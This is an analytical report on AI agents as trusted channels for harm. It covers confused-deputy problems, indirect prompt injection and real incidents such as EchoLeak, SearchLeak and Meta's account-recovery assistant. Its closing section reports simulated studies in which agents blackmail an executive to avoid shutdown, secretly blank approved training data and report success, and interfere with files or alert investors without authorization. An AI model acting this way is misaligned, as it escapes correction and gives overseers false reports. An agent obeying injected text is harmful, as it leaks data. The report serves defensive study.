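# AI assistants as trusted channels for harmful actions inside organizations

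## How does an AI assistant become a trusted channel?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can read a mailbox, query a database, send a payment order or change code. An assistant is an agent that serves people directly. Organizations that use agents give them accounts and network access, much as they would a new employee. Staff and other software then accept most of what the agents do without checking each action. This institutional trust allows laundering, in which a harmful action is carried out through a trusted agent and so looks like the agent's ordinary, authorized work.

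A company might set up a procurement agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid friction, the company gives it broad access to financial systems, email and the contract archive, and reviews those permissions once, on the day the agent goes live. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and stop checking it. Then an attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can now do anything the agent is permitted to do. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit log records every step under the agent's identity, so the entries look legitimate and the company discovers the attack late.

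This invented case comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the other countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced its release on 1 May (CISA, 2026). The attacker compromised the tool, but the company caused all the other failures through decisions that probably looked sensible at the time.

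### From a request to an action

Suppose a buyer at the company asks the agent to pay the invoices that arrived this week. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe what happens next as a loop. At each step the model receives the person's request, a record of what the agent has done so far and what came back, and a memory that holds standing instructions and notes from earlier sessions. From these it generates the next action. In their notation,

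a_t ~ f(· | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t)

where f is the model, p the request, Tr the record up to the previous step and M the memory. The tilde means that the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same request can lead to different actions on different days. The result of the action joins the record and the loop runs again.

The model only produces text. To look up an invoice, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, and the software around the model executes that call with credentials the company has issued. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool call broadly, as any request through the model that makes an outside system read, write, send, compute or retrieve something. Reading counts because what an agent reads can shape what it does next. The paper also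 cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published for one connection standard, the Model Context Protocol, between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions as well as look things up.

The buyer's request passes through the application to the model, then to the tool, and finally to the accounting system that moves the money. The accounting system receives an amount, a destination and a valid credential, but not the buyer's original words, the emails the agent read on the way, or the reason the model chose this account number. Longer chains lose more of this context, since an agent may hand part of the job to a sub-agent with a shortened description of the task. Surapani and colleagues describe the resulting action as authenticated but "semantically detached from the original authorization".

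### Where the trust comes in

The simplest form of trust is a credential. An access token lets its holder use a service within stated limits, and an accounting system accepts a payment order because the token is valid.

Companies also keep allow lists of senders, programs or destinations that their network filters let through without further checks. An agent that must reach vendors and banks cannot work unless its traffic is on these lists. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated lists can leave agents with access nobody intended. Once a coding agent is allowed to commit changes, automated systems can test and release its code as they would a developer's.

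An assistant can also become a trusted channel through the messages it sends. If a procurement agent tells a vendor about new payment terms in a thread where the last forty messages were genuine, the vendor has little reason to call and check. Other agents have even less reason to check. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes systems in which agents accept instructions or summaries from one another without verifying anyone's authority, so a forged message from a compromised low-privilege agent can cause a more powerful one to act.

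A company that checked every payment, commit and email by hand would have no use for the agent, so carelessness does not fully explain why some of its actions go unchecked.

The usual mistake is to treat a check on identity as a check on the action. Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether policy permits that particular action, on that object, for that task. The procurement agent passes authentication every time, even when the attacker is using it. It was authorized only once, at deployment, for whole categories of action. The same guidance describes a customer-support agent with a similar weakness, which keeps relying on permission decisions stored at start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

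The model's own judgement cannot fill the gap either. Surapani and colleagues treat the model's choice of a tool as a proposal that another part of the system must approve or refuse. That part must identify the principal behind the proposal. A principal is any person, organization or program whose authority can be granted, limited and recorded. With an agent, the principal is often unclear, because the agent has its own permissions, acts for a user who has different ones, and reads text from people who have none.

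### Hardy's compiler

The problem is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to files in the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

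Hardy then considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler could block writes outside the user's own directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could block writes to the system directory by name, but the directory had no name yet when the programmers wrote the code, and some users were allowed to write there. It could block writes to the billing file, but there were other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

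The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when Tymshare later granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two but soon found that some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to write to it. A user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and could do so only if they already had that capability.

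Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, turns the story into a definition. Let a privilege be a pair (o, r), an operation o on a resource r, such as writing to the billing file, and let Priv(X) be the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a privilege (o, r) such that:

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the privilege.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it.
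3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

The definition requires only that one party caused an action and a different party's authority made it possible. It does not require malice or a software bug.

### Two ways to borrow authority

People who write about AI agents use "confused deputy" for two different situations, and the difference matters for defence.

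In one case, a low-privileged user exploits the agent's greater permissions. Siu and colleagues use the term only for this case. In their example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salaries, and the agent, which has access, provides them. The Five Eyes guidance gives a more serious example, in which a malicious insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent has permission to do both, so it deletes evidence during routine maintenance.

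The security firm Quarkslab built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the flaw. A logged-in patient could obtain another patient's records because the tool that fetched records accepted any patient number the model supplied. Stricter instructions to the model blocked the plain request, but a document with hidden text exposed the records again. The fix that worked was changing the tool to check the requested record against the patient's login session.

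In the other situation, an outsider uses a legitimate user's permissions through text that the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues describe a person who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message, from an outsider with no account in the company, contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, calls this kind of case a confused deputy.

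Gallo's definition can cover both cases if U stands for whoever originated the request. The cases differ in whom the company's systems identify as U. When an employee asks for salaries, the tool can compare the request with the employee's own rights and refuse it, much as Quarkslab's repaired tool does. When a stranger's email prompts a payment, the request passes the same check because the job belongs to the buyer, who is allowed to pay invoices. A company can therefore fix the salary problem completely without reducing the invoice problem.

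The procurement scenario combines the two. An outside attacker gets in through a tool, then uses the agent's excessive permissions to do things that no normal user could.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

The invoice case is an instance of indirect prompt injection: someone places text in an email, document or web page, and an agent that reads it follows it as an instruction. The writer needs no access to the agent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the application. (In direct injection, the person typing to the agent is the one who tries to override its standing instructions.)

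An AI assistant should sometimes follow a stranger's instructions. Siu and colleagues give the example of a cooking agent using the oven temperature from a recipe on a website. They count an instruction as indirect injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. Injections are therefore hard to filter out, because legitimate work can also involve acting on instructions from strangers. A procurement agent, for example, has to process invoices, which are requests from outsiders to send money to a particular account.

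David C's title refers to an old attack on databases, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the user's text separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the operator's rules, the buyer's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and predicts what comes next. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully solve the problem, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

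Developers label each stretch of text by its source and train models to give the labels weight. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the model was least confused about the source of the text to 70% where it was most confused.

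Training has greatly reduced how often prompt injection succeeds, though less for indirect injection than for direct. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% for robustness to direct injection and 97.13% for indirect. If the missing 2.87% are successful attacks and attempts are independent, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in 24 tries. Either assumption could be wrong, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Still, a failure rate that would be excellent for a spam filter is worrying for an assistant that can pay invoices.

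More training of the same kind may not close the gap either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more injection examples left agents easier to hijack; a large collection of test attacks can be one attack repeated many times. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. The accompanying design advice, to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, does not depend on the conjecture being true in every case.

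### One bad payment, four possible causes

Suppose the procurement agent's account pays the right amount to the wrong bank account. An outsider may have manipulated the agent through text in an email or the output of a tool. In that case, the agent and its credential are genuine, but the outsider chose where the money went.

An attacker can also steal the agent's identity. Agents prove who they are with secret keys or tokens. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that attackers can steal these when organizations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them badly. A thief with the key can send a payment order directly, without involving the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection doesn't prevent this attack. *Delegation Without Trust* lists token theft as a separate threat from the manipulated agent.

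Harm can also occur without an attacker. A misaligned agent pursues aims, or uses means, that its operator did not intend. In the agencies' example, an agent whose goal is to keep a system running switches off security updates because they require restarts. Similarly, a procurement agent with a target for prompt payment might start paying invoices that the company disputes. Siu and colleagues distinguish this kind of drift from a more serious kind of misalignment, in which the agent acts on objectives it has generated itself, such as avoiding shutdown.

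The last possibility is that the assistant makes a mistake. Language models produce plausible details where they lack knowledge, and an invented account number looks much like a real one. Mistakes are not always clearly distinct from misalignment, and the agencies discuss misread instructions as a form of goal misalignment. One rough test is whether better information would correct the behavior. An agent that had the wrong account number will pay correctly once it has the right one, while an agent that pays disputed invoices to meet its target may already know they are disputed.

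A compromised tool can disrupt this sorting. Siu and colleagues describe one that accepts a proper order, redirects it and returns a false confirmation. The agent has done nothing wrong and cannot know that anything went wrong.

The cause of a harmful action matters little for prevention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that an agent's actions need the same limits whether the trouble comes from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. A payment cap in the accounting system would also limit a thief who had the agent's key. Repair does depend on the cause, because replacing the key won't stop an agent from paying disputed invoices, and retraining the model won't help if the key was stolen. The cause may be hard to tell from the log, where the entry may be the same in every case: the procurement agent, using valid credentials, paid a supplier.

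## How have outside attackers used the trust given to AI agents?

The procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance is hypothetical, but similar attacks have happened. Since January 2025, researchers have shown that outsiders could make assistants from Microsoft and Salesforce leak company data. Criminals have taken over Instagram accounts through a Meta support assistant and copied customer databases using keys belonging to an AI chat product. Other attackers inserted their own code into the official releases of two coding agents.

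### EchoLeak: an email in, a web request out

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant in Microsoft's office software, including Outlook, Word and Teams. To answer a question about a company's business, it searches the emails and files the user is allowed to open and gives the results to a language model along with the question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in January 2025, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024.

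A flaw in Copilot let an outsider with no account at the company steal data by sending an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about something confidential, its search could retrieve the outsider's email along with the company's documents, and the model could follow instructions in that email. Security people call this a zero-click flaw because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

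An attacker could get data out through the programs that displayed Copilot's answers. These programs loaded some web content automatically, and a request for web content can carry data with it. An administrator who reviewed Copilot's permissions might reasonably have missed this route, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Microsoft had anticipated the risk and restricted such requests to an allow list of sites, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses on request. The data could therefore go to Microsoft's server, as the policy required, and the server would pass it to the attacker.

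Whoever approved that address had in effect assumed that data sent to Microsoft would stay with Microsoft. In Aim's demonstration, a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and a filter meant to remove outside links from answers also failed. The employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft had begun fixing it by April 2025 and finished in May. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June Microsoft published the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw outside the research.

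EchoLeak was a demonstration of a real flaw in a real product, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and describe the injection as "weaponized". Their timeline records no exploitation beyond that demonstration. They write that no one had confirmed a real breach through prompt injection before EchoLeak, and on their evidence, that was still true afterwards.

Microsoft did somewhat more than fix the individual vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral report that it began to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that it reportedly gave customers options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. The second measure addresses the cause more directly, but an assistant that ignores emails from customers is little help to a salesperson whose work consists of them.

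### SearchLeak: a different approved route

A year later, Dolev Taler, a researcher at the security firm Varonis, found a similar way to get data out through another part of Copilot. One click on a link could make Copilot's enterprise search tool look through the victim's mailbox and send out what it found, without the victim typing anything. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) explains that the model received the search text in the link as an instruction.

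The link led to a genuine Microsoft address. Many companies filter links by the reputation of the site they lead to, and such a filter would probably have allowed this one. The data then left through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the allow list and could fetch images from any address a user supplied. Microsoft had a safeguard to neutralize dangerous content in Copilot's answers, but it took effect only once an answer was complete. Because the browser displayed the answer as it arrived, the request had already been sent by then.

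Copilot worked with the victim's full permissions, so an attacker could have reached the victim's emails, calendar entries, and any shared files that Copilot had indexed. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* identifies one-time login codes and password-reset links as the most urgent targets, since they often stay valid for several minutes. An attacker could have used one to take over an account unrelated to Copilot.

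Microsoft's official record of the flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, is dated 4 June 2026. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but it scores 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, lower than EchoLeak's 9.3 because the victim has to click. The record lists the flaw as not exploited, and Microsoft had already fixed it on its servers.

EchoLeak and SearchLeak entered Copilot by different means and sent data out through different services, so even a perfect fix for the first would not have stopped the second. The Next Web therefore overstates the link between these two when it describes the Copilot disclosures as a series in which each attack got past the protections that the previous fix was supposed to establish. However, the allow list still rested on the assumption that approved services were safe. Microsoft had dealt with a Teams service that would forward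 a request anywhere, but a Bing service with the same ability was still approved. Taler advises security teams to treat any approved site that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to get out.

Reprompt, an earlier flaw that Taler found in the consumer version of Copilot, is a better example of the pattern. It used the same kind of link. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique worked against the enterprise product, which was supposed to have additional guardrails. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that after SearchLeak, Varonis found another flaw in both versions of Copilot. It also involved a crafted link, and Microsoft patched it in August 2026.

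### Forms that anyone could fill in

Microsoft's customers use Copilot Studio to build their own agents. A company might connect one to a form on its website, so that the agent reads each submission and starts the paperwork. The security firm Capsule found that text typed into such a form could redirect the agent. In Capsule's test, the agent looked up customer records and emailed them to an outside address.

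The company in this scenario would have trusted the form and the agent's permission to send mail. Claw Times reports that nothing cleaned the form's text or separated it from the agent's standing instructions before it reached the model. The company's data-loss prevention software, which is supposed to stop confidential material from leaving, did not react because the agent was authorized to send the message through Outlook. Microsoft's own safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious during the test but did not stop the data from leaving.

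Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Microsoft's public record, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), followed a week later under the number CVE-2026-21520. The database entry *Copilot Studio* (2026) rates exploit code for the flaw as "unproven" and links to no public example, but this does not establish whether anyone used the flaw.

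Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) treats the flaw as repaired, and there is no good reason yet to think otherwise. Claw Times claims that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but the only leak it describes happened in Capsule's tests. It gives no date for those tests, which may well have come before the patch.

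Agentforce is Salesforce's product for building agents on top of its customer database. Capsule showed that a stranger could write instructions into a public sales enquiry form and have the agent email customer data back, with no upper limit on the amount. Another firm, Noma Labs, had disclosed a way to get data out of Agentforce in September 2025, and Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses. Capsule's attack still worked after that fix because the list does not restrict email.

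After Capsule's disclosure, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also made human confirmation the default before an agent sends email. Confirmation covers more cases than an address list because it applies to any message, whatever text prompted it, but it leaves people with some of the work the agent was supposed to save.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was bringing an AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts that could reset passwords and do other account maintenance. Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on the product page, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Instagram users who lose an account often can't reach a human, and recovery can take weeks. Meta credits its automated support agents with a 30% rise over the previous year in the number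 of users in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts.

The assistant also helped hackers by sending password-reset links for other people's accounts to email addresses the hackers chose. On the last weekend of May, intruders posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017, and of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora and the home security company SimpliSafe lost control of accounts as well. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the hackers also boasted of seizing short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

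Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, the same day instructions for using it were spreading on Telegram. The thefts had started well before then. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* reports that Meta's filing with the Maine attorney general dates the incident to 17 April, more than six weeks earlier.

#### How many accounts

The same filing puts the number of people affected at 20,225, while some outlets give 34,000, a figure from internal Meta documents that New York Times reporters saw. The two figures are compatible because they count different things. According to *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026), roughly 34,000 accounts were affected in some way, and hackers got into about 20,000 of them. In more than 3,500 cases they also changed the user name. The 14,000 or so accounts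 they did not get into were probably ones where someone triggered a reset but could not log in, though that is an inference.

Meta's count of 20,225 users is an upper limit. It includes every user whose password had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message), and whose account an unauthorized person had probably logged in to. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* notes that some of those logins may have come from the rightful owners, who had used the tool for its proper purpose. Meta does not know what the intruders read, but they could have seen private messages, birth dates and phone numbers.

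Two-factor authentication seems to have prevented theft. The hackers who published a video of the method said it failed against every account that had this protection turned on, and Meta's description of the flaw matches their claim.

#### Was the AI at fault?

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, maintains that the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". Meta attributes the failure to what it calls a separate code path. Before sending a reset link, the system should have compared the address the person supplied with the one on file for the account and refused if they differed, but that check did not work. A Meta spokesperson, Andy Stone, told the New York Times that some internal checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

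Much of the press coverage said the assistant had been tricked. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, compared the episode to social engineering, in which a con artist talks a human support worker into handing over an account. Goldin said chatbots are as eager to help and as open to persuasion as those workers.

The hackers used hardly any persuasion and made a plain request, as part of ordinary account recovery, for something the assistant had the power to do. Simon Willison, a programmer and prominent writer on prompt injection, thought the case barely counted as an example of it. Willison (2026) blamed the decision to connect a support system to a chatbot that could take a person through the entire recovery process.

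One way to test Meta's defence is to imagine a web form in place of the assistant that asks for an account name and an email address. If the form relied on the same faulty check, thieves could have used it to get the same links. On that reasoning, the language model did not fail. The recovery tool was a confused deputy, much like Quarkslab's medical assistant.

Meta is still responsible, despite the comparison with a web form. A more suspicious assistant might have hesitated before sending a link for the Obama White House account to an unfamiliar address, but no one should rely on that. Meta gave a system open to anyone the power to start an account takeover, with only one check to prevent it. In March, it told the public that it was "rigorously testing" its AI support systems. A test in which one employee tried to recover another's account using the wrong email address would have revealed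 the fault.

Meta's account of the cause is the only detailed one. The videos show the assistant complying with the request, but not what happened in the systems behind it. Meta also had a motive to protect its agents' reputation, since in early June it was introducing a "business agent" that other companies could use to deal with their customers. Still, a missing identity check is embarrassing to admit to regulators, and the explanation fits everything the hackers demonstrated.

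Meta switched off the tool on the day it discovered the flaw and cancelled the reset links sent through the faulty path. It locked the affected accounts until their owners proved their identity, and promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool. It also began reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan describe, the company at first took a narrow lesson from the flaw, and staff agreed to pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their passwords, and leave every other AI product running.

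### Keys to other people's data

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, sells software for sales teams. Drift needs to send information from these chats to each company's customer database, and many of those databases run on Salesforce. Companies that used Salesforce would give Drift an access token for their Salesforce data, and Drift would keep the token so it could reconnect later.

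In August 2025 someone stole those tokens. Google analysts, who track the thief as UNC6395, published the first detailed account on 26 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It reports that the thief exported large amounts of data from many companies from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google later said that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

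Salesforce treated anyone who presented Drift's valid token as Drift, so the thief did not need to manipulate a model or even talk to the chat agent. Larsen and colleagues stress that the core Salesforce platform had no vulnerability, which is correct in the narrow sense that it handled a valid credential as designed.

This was arguably an ordinary theft of credentials that could have happened through a calendar app, since the AI in Drift made no difference to how the theft worked. The case is relevant because of the access that Drift required. An agent that acts across a company's systems needs standing permission to enter them, and a vendor that runs the agent for hundreds of companies holds credentials for all of their systems. An attacker who breaches the vendor can therefore get into every customer's systems.

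The analysts concluded that the thief mainly wanted more credentials. After copying the data, the thief searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage company. Any credentials found there could have given the thief access to other systems that had never been connected to Drift.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft initially indicated that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Google corrected this on 28 August, reporting that the thief had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token they had ever stored with the product as compromised.

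The thief had tried to hide the activity by deleting the records of individual database queries, but the underlying logs survived. Google told companies to search those logs for unusual activity by the account that Drift, the chat product, used to connect. The thief's entries would appear under Drift's name, mixed in with its legitimate ones.

### Releases from a trusted maker

A coding agent usually reaches its users as a software package. Programmers install the updates without reading them because they trust the maker and trust that anything its release system publishes is the maker's work. Attackers have exploited that trust at least twice.

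Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that programmers add to their editor as an extension. In July 2025 an outsider committed code to the public repository where Amazon develops the extension. According to Amazon's security bulletin, this was possible because an access token in the project's build configuration had overly broad permissions. The automated release process then shipped the change to users in version 1.84.0. The added code was meant to start the coding agent on the user's machine and instruct it to delete files and cloud resources.

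An attacker got code containing a destructive instruction for an AI agent into an official release of Amazon's extension, but a syntax error kept the code from working. Amazon reported that the code had changed nothing in any customer's systems. It replaced the credentials, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0. If the code had run, the agent would have received the instruction from Amazon's own extension and carried it out with the programmer's permissions.

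The second case concerns Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, the registry from which programmers install JavaScript packages. According to the maintainers' advisory, the only difference from the genuine release was that installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the people who received it had not asked for it. After about eight hours, the maintainers withdrew the package, published a clean version, revoked the token and changed their release process so that it no longer depends on a long-lived token that someone could steal.

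Eight days before the attack, the security researcher Adnan Khan had published a way to obtain Cline's publishing credentials. The method began with an AI agent that Cline's maintainers used to sort bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent read all of them. It ran inside the same build infrastructure the maintainers used for releases. The maintainers shut the agent down after Khan's disclosure, but they later said they had revoked the wrong token and left the exposed one working.

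The thief probably got the token by the route Khan described. If so, Cline is the only case here in which injected text contributed to a criminal's successful attack. The text only helped the thief get the token, though. After that, the attack worked like the Drift theft, with npm accepting a package because the token was valid.

### Demonstrations and attacks

The only known attackers in the Copilot and Agentforce cases were researchers. Microsoft's assurances about EchoLeak and SearchLeak are short (a single word for SearchLeak), but they are somewhat credible because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can search its own logs. It also fixed each flaw before the details were published, so copying the method from a researcher's write-up would not have worked.

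Attackers could still have used the flaws before they were repaired, which took about four months after Aim reported EchoLeak and 52 days after Capsule reported the Copilot Studio flaw. During that time, a successful theft would have looked like an employee asking Copilot a question, followed by a request to a Microsoft address. Because such a theft is hard to notice, the absence of evidence means less than it would for a visible attack, such as defacing the Obama White House account. There is no specific reason to suspect hidden victims, but the record can't rule out a few.

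Some people have certainly used prompt injection outside research, though to influence recommendations rather than to steal. Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 hidden prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make AI assistants favour particular products or sources. In their hypothetical example, a chief financial officer asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, and it confidently recommends one that planted a hidden prompt. This also exploits the company's trust in its assistant, and it takes little effort. The assistant doesn't need to take any forbidden action, because the company signs the contract itself.

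The attackers who did cause damage, or tried to, mostly relied on older weaknesses: a missing identity check at Meta, stolen tokens at Salesloft and Cline, and a token with excessive permissions at Amazon. An injected instruction may fail, and an attacker who emails a Copilot user has to wait for the user to ask the right question, whereas a stolen token works until someone revokes it. As long as such tokens are easy to get, criminals have little need for more ingenious methods, and the rarity of those methods so far is weak evidence about how well they would work.

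Meta's check on the email address failed. In the other cases, the decisive checks mostly worked, but they didn't establish who had chosen the action or where the data would end up. Link filters could confirm that a link led to Microsoft, and the allow list could confirm that a request was going to Bing. Salesforce and npm confirmed that a token was valid. The approvals had usually been sensible when granted, much as Tymshare had a good reason to let its compiler write to the system directory. Drift, for example, needed access to Salesforce to record sales enquiries, and it still needed that access while the thief was using it.

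## Would a misaligned agent misuse the trust it is given?

People chose the targets in the thefts at Meta and Salesloft, but a misaligned agent could do similar damage without an attacker. This concern rests on three premises: the agent has legitimate access to things it could damage; its aims or methods differ from what its operator intended; and its harmful actions look so much like its ordinary work that nobody stops them in time.

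A company is in serious trouble only if an agent has bad aims, has the access to act on them, and avoids detection. A procurement agent with bad aims but no access to payments can do little, and one with access that tried to empty the company's account in a single transfer would probably set off the bank's fraud checks.

Nobody disputes the premise about access, because companies grant that access on purpose. The evidence on the other two premises comes mostly from simulated workplaces and from security tests that went wrong in 2026.

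### Blackmail at a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on 16 models from several developers. Each model ran as an email agent at a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and permission to send messages on its own. In the best-known scenario, the company's email showed that an executive was about to shut the agent down and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the agent threatened to expose the affair. Other scenarios tested whether an agent would leak confidential documents to a competitor, or let an executive die.

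Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. These were repeated runs of one scenario, though The Jerusalem Post reports misconduct in up to 96% of "tested scenarios". The newspaper adds that misconduct was most likely when a model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals.

Critics called the scenarios contrived because the agent had almost no choice except to blackmail someone or be replaced, and it learned of the affair just when the information became useful. The researchers conceded much of this, saying that they had restricted the options deliberately and knew of no such conduct in real deployments. But they replied that models from competing developers had behaved similarly, so the cause was unlikely to be a quirk of one company's training.

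That reply is weaker than it looks, because competing models learn from much of the same text and could all have recognized the same plot. Anthropic's later explanation supports this objection. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company now traces the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says it has removed the behavior from newer models. A model that acts out a familiar story can still do harm if a real company's email resembles the story.

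### Sabotage with a clean status report

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) tested newer models for other failures, again in simulated workplaces. In one simulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a fictional project at Google DeepMind. The team planned a training run to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent objected, the project lead overruled it and restricted its posting rights, and the run went ahead on schedule.

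The agent had secretly replaced the approved data with blanks, so the run changed nothing. It then reported a successful run with no errors. It admitted the substitution only after the project lead asked directly whether the run had used the approved data.

All three premises hold here, at least inside the simulation. The agent had the access because its job required it. It acted on an objection that the team had considered and rejected. Its status report looked like any other, and if no one had asked it that direct question, the team would have used the unchanged model, believing that the procedure had worked.

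Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorized change once, and the other ten models never did. Because 20 runs is a small sample, a standard confidence interval for Gemini's true rate of covert sabotage runs from about a third to three quarters, and a model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still commit it as often as one time in six. The researchers also adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models.

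Open disobedience was much more common. Each of the 12 models interfered without authorization in at least two of its 20 runs, usually by blocking the job or altering files and then telling the team. Overriding an operator's decision is still misconduct, but a team that knows about it can reverse it the same morning.

In another scenario, a founder was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000. He asked GPT-5.5, running as an agent on his laptop, to tidy up the accounts. The agent removed the payment from the file and drafted a reply to an investor that left it out, but refused to rewrite the board minutes. In a different run, the same model passed the founder's private records to a lawyer and, after the founder told it to stop, warned the investors. Both responses broke OpenAI's published rules for its models, under which the agent should simply have refused to help.

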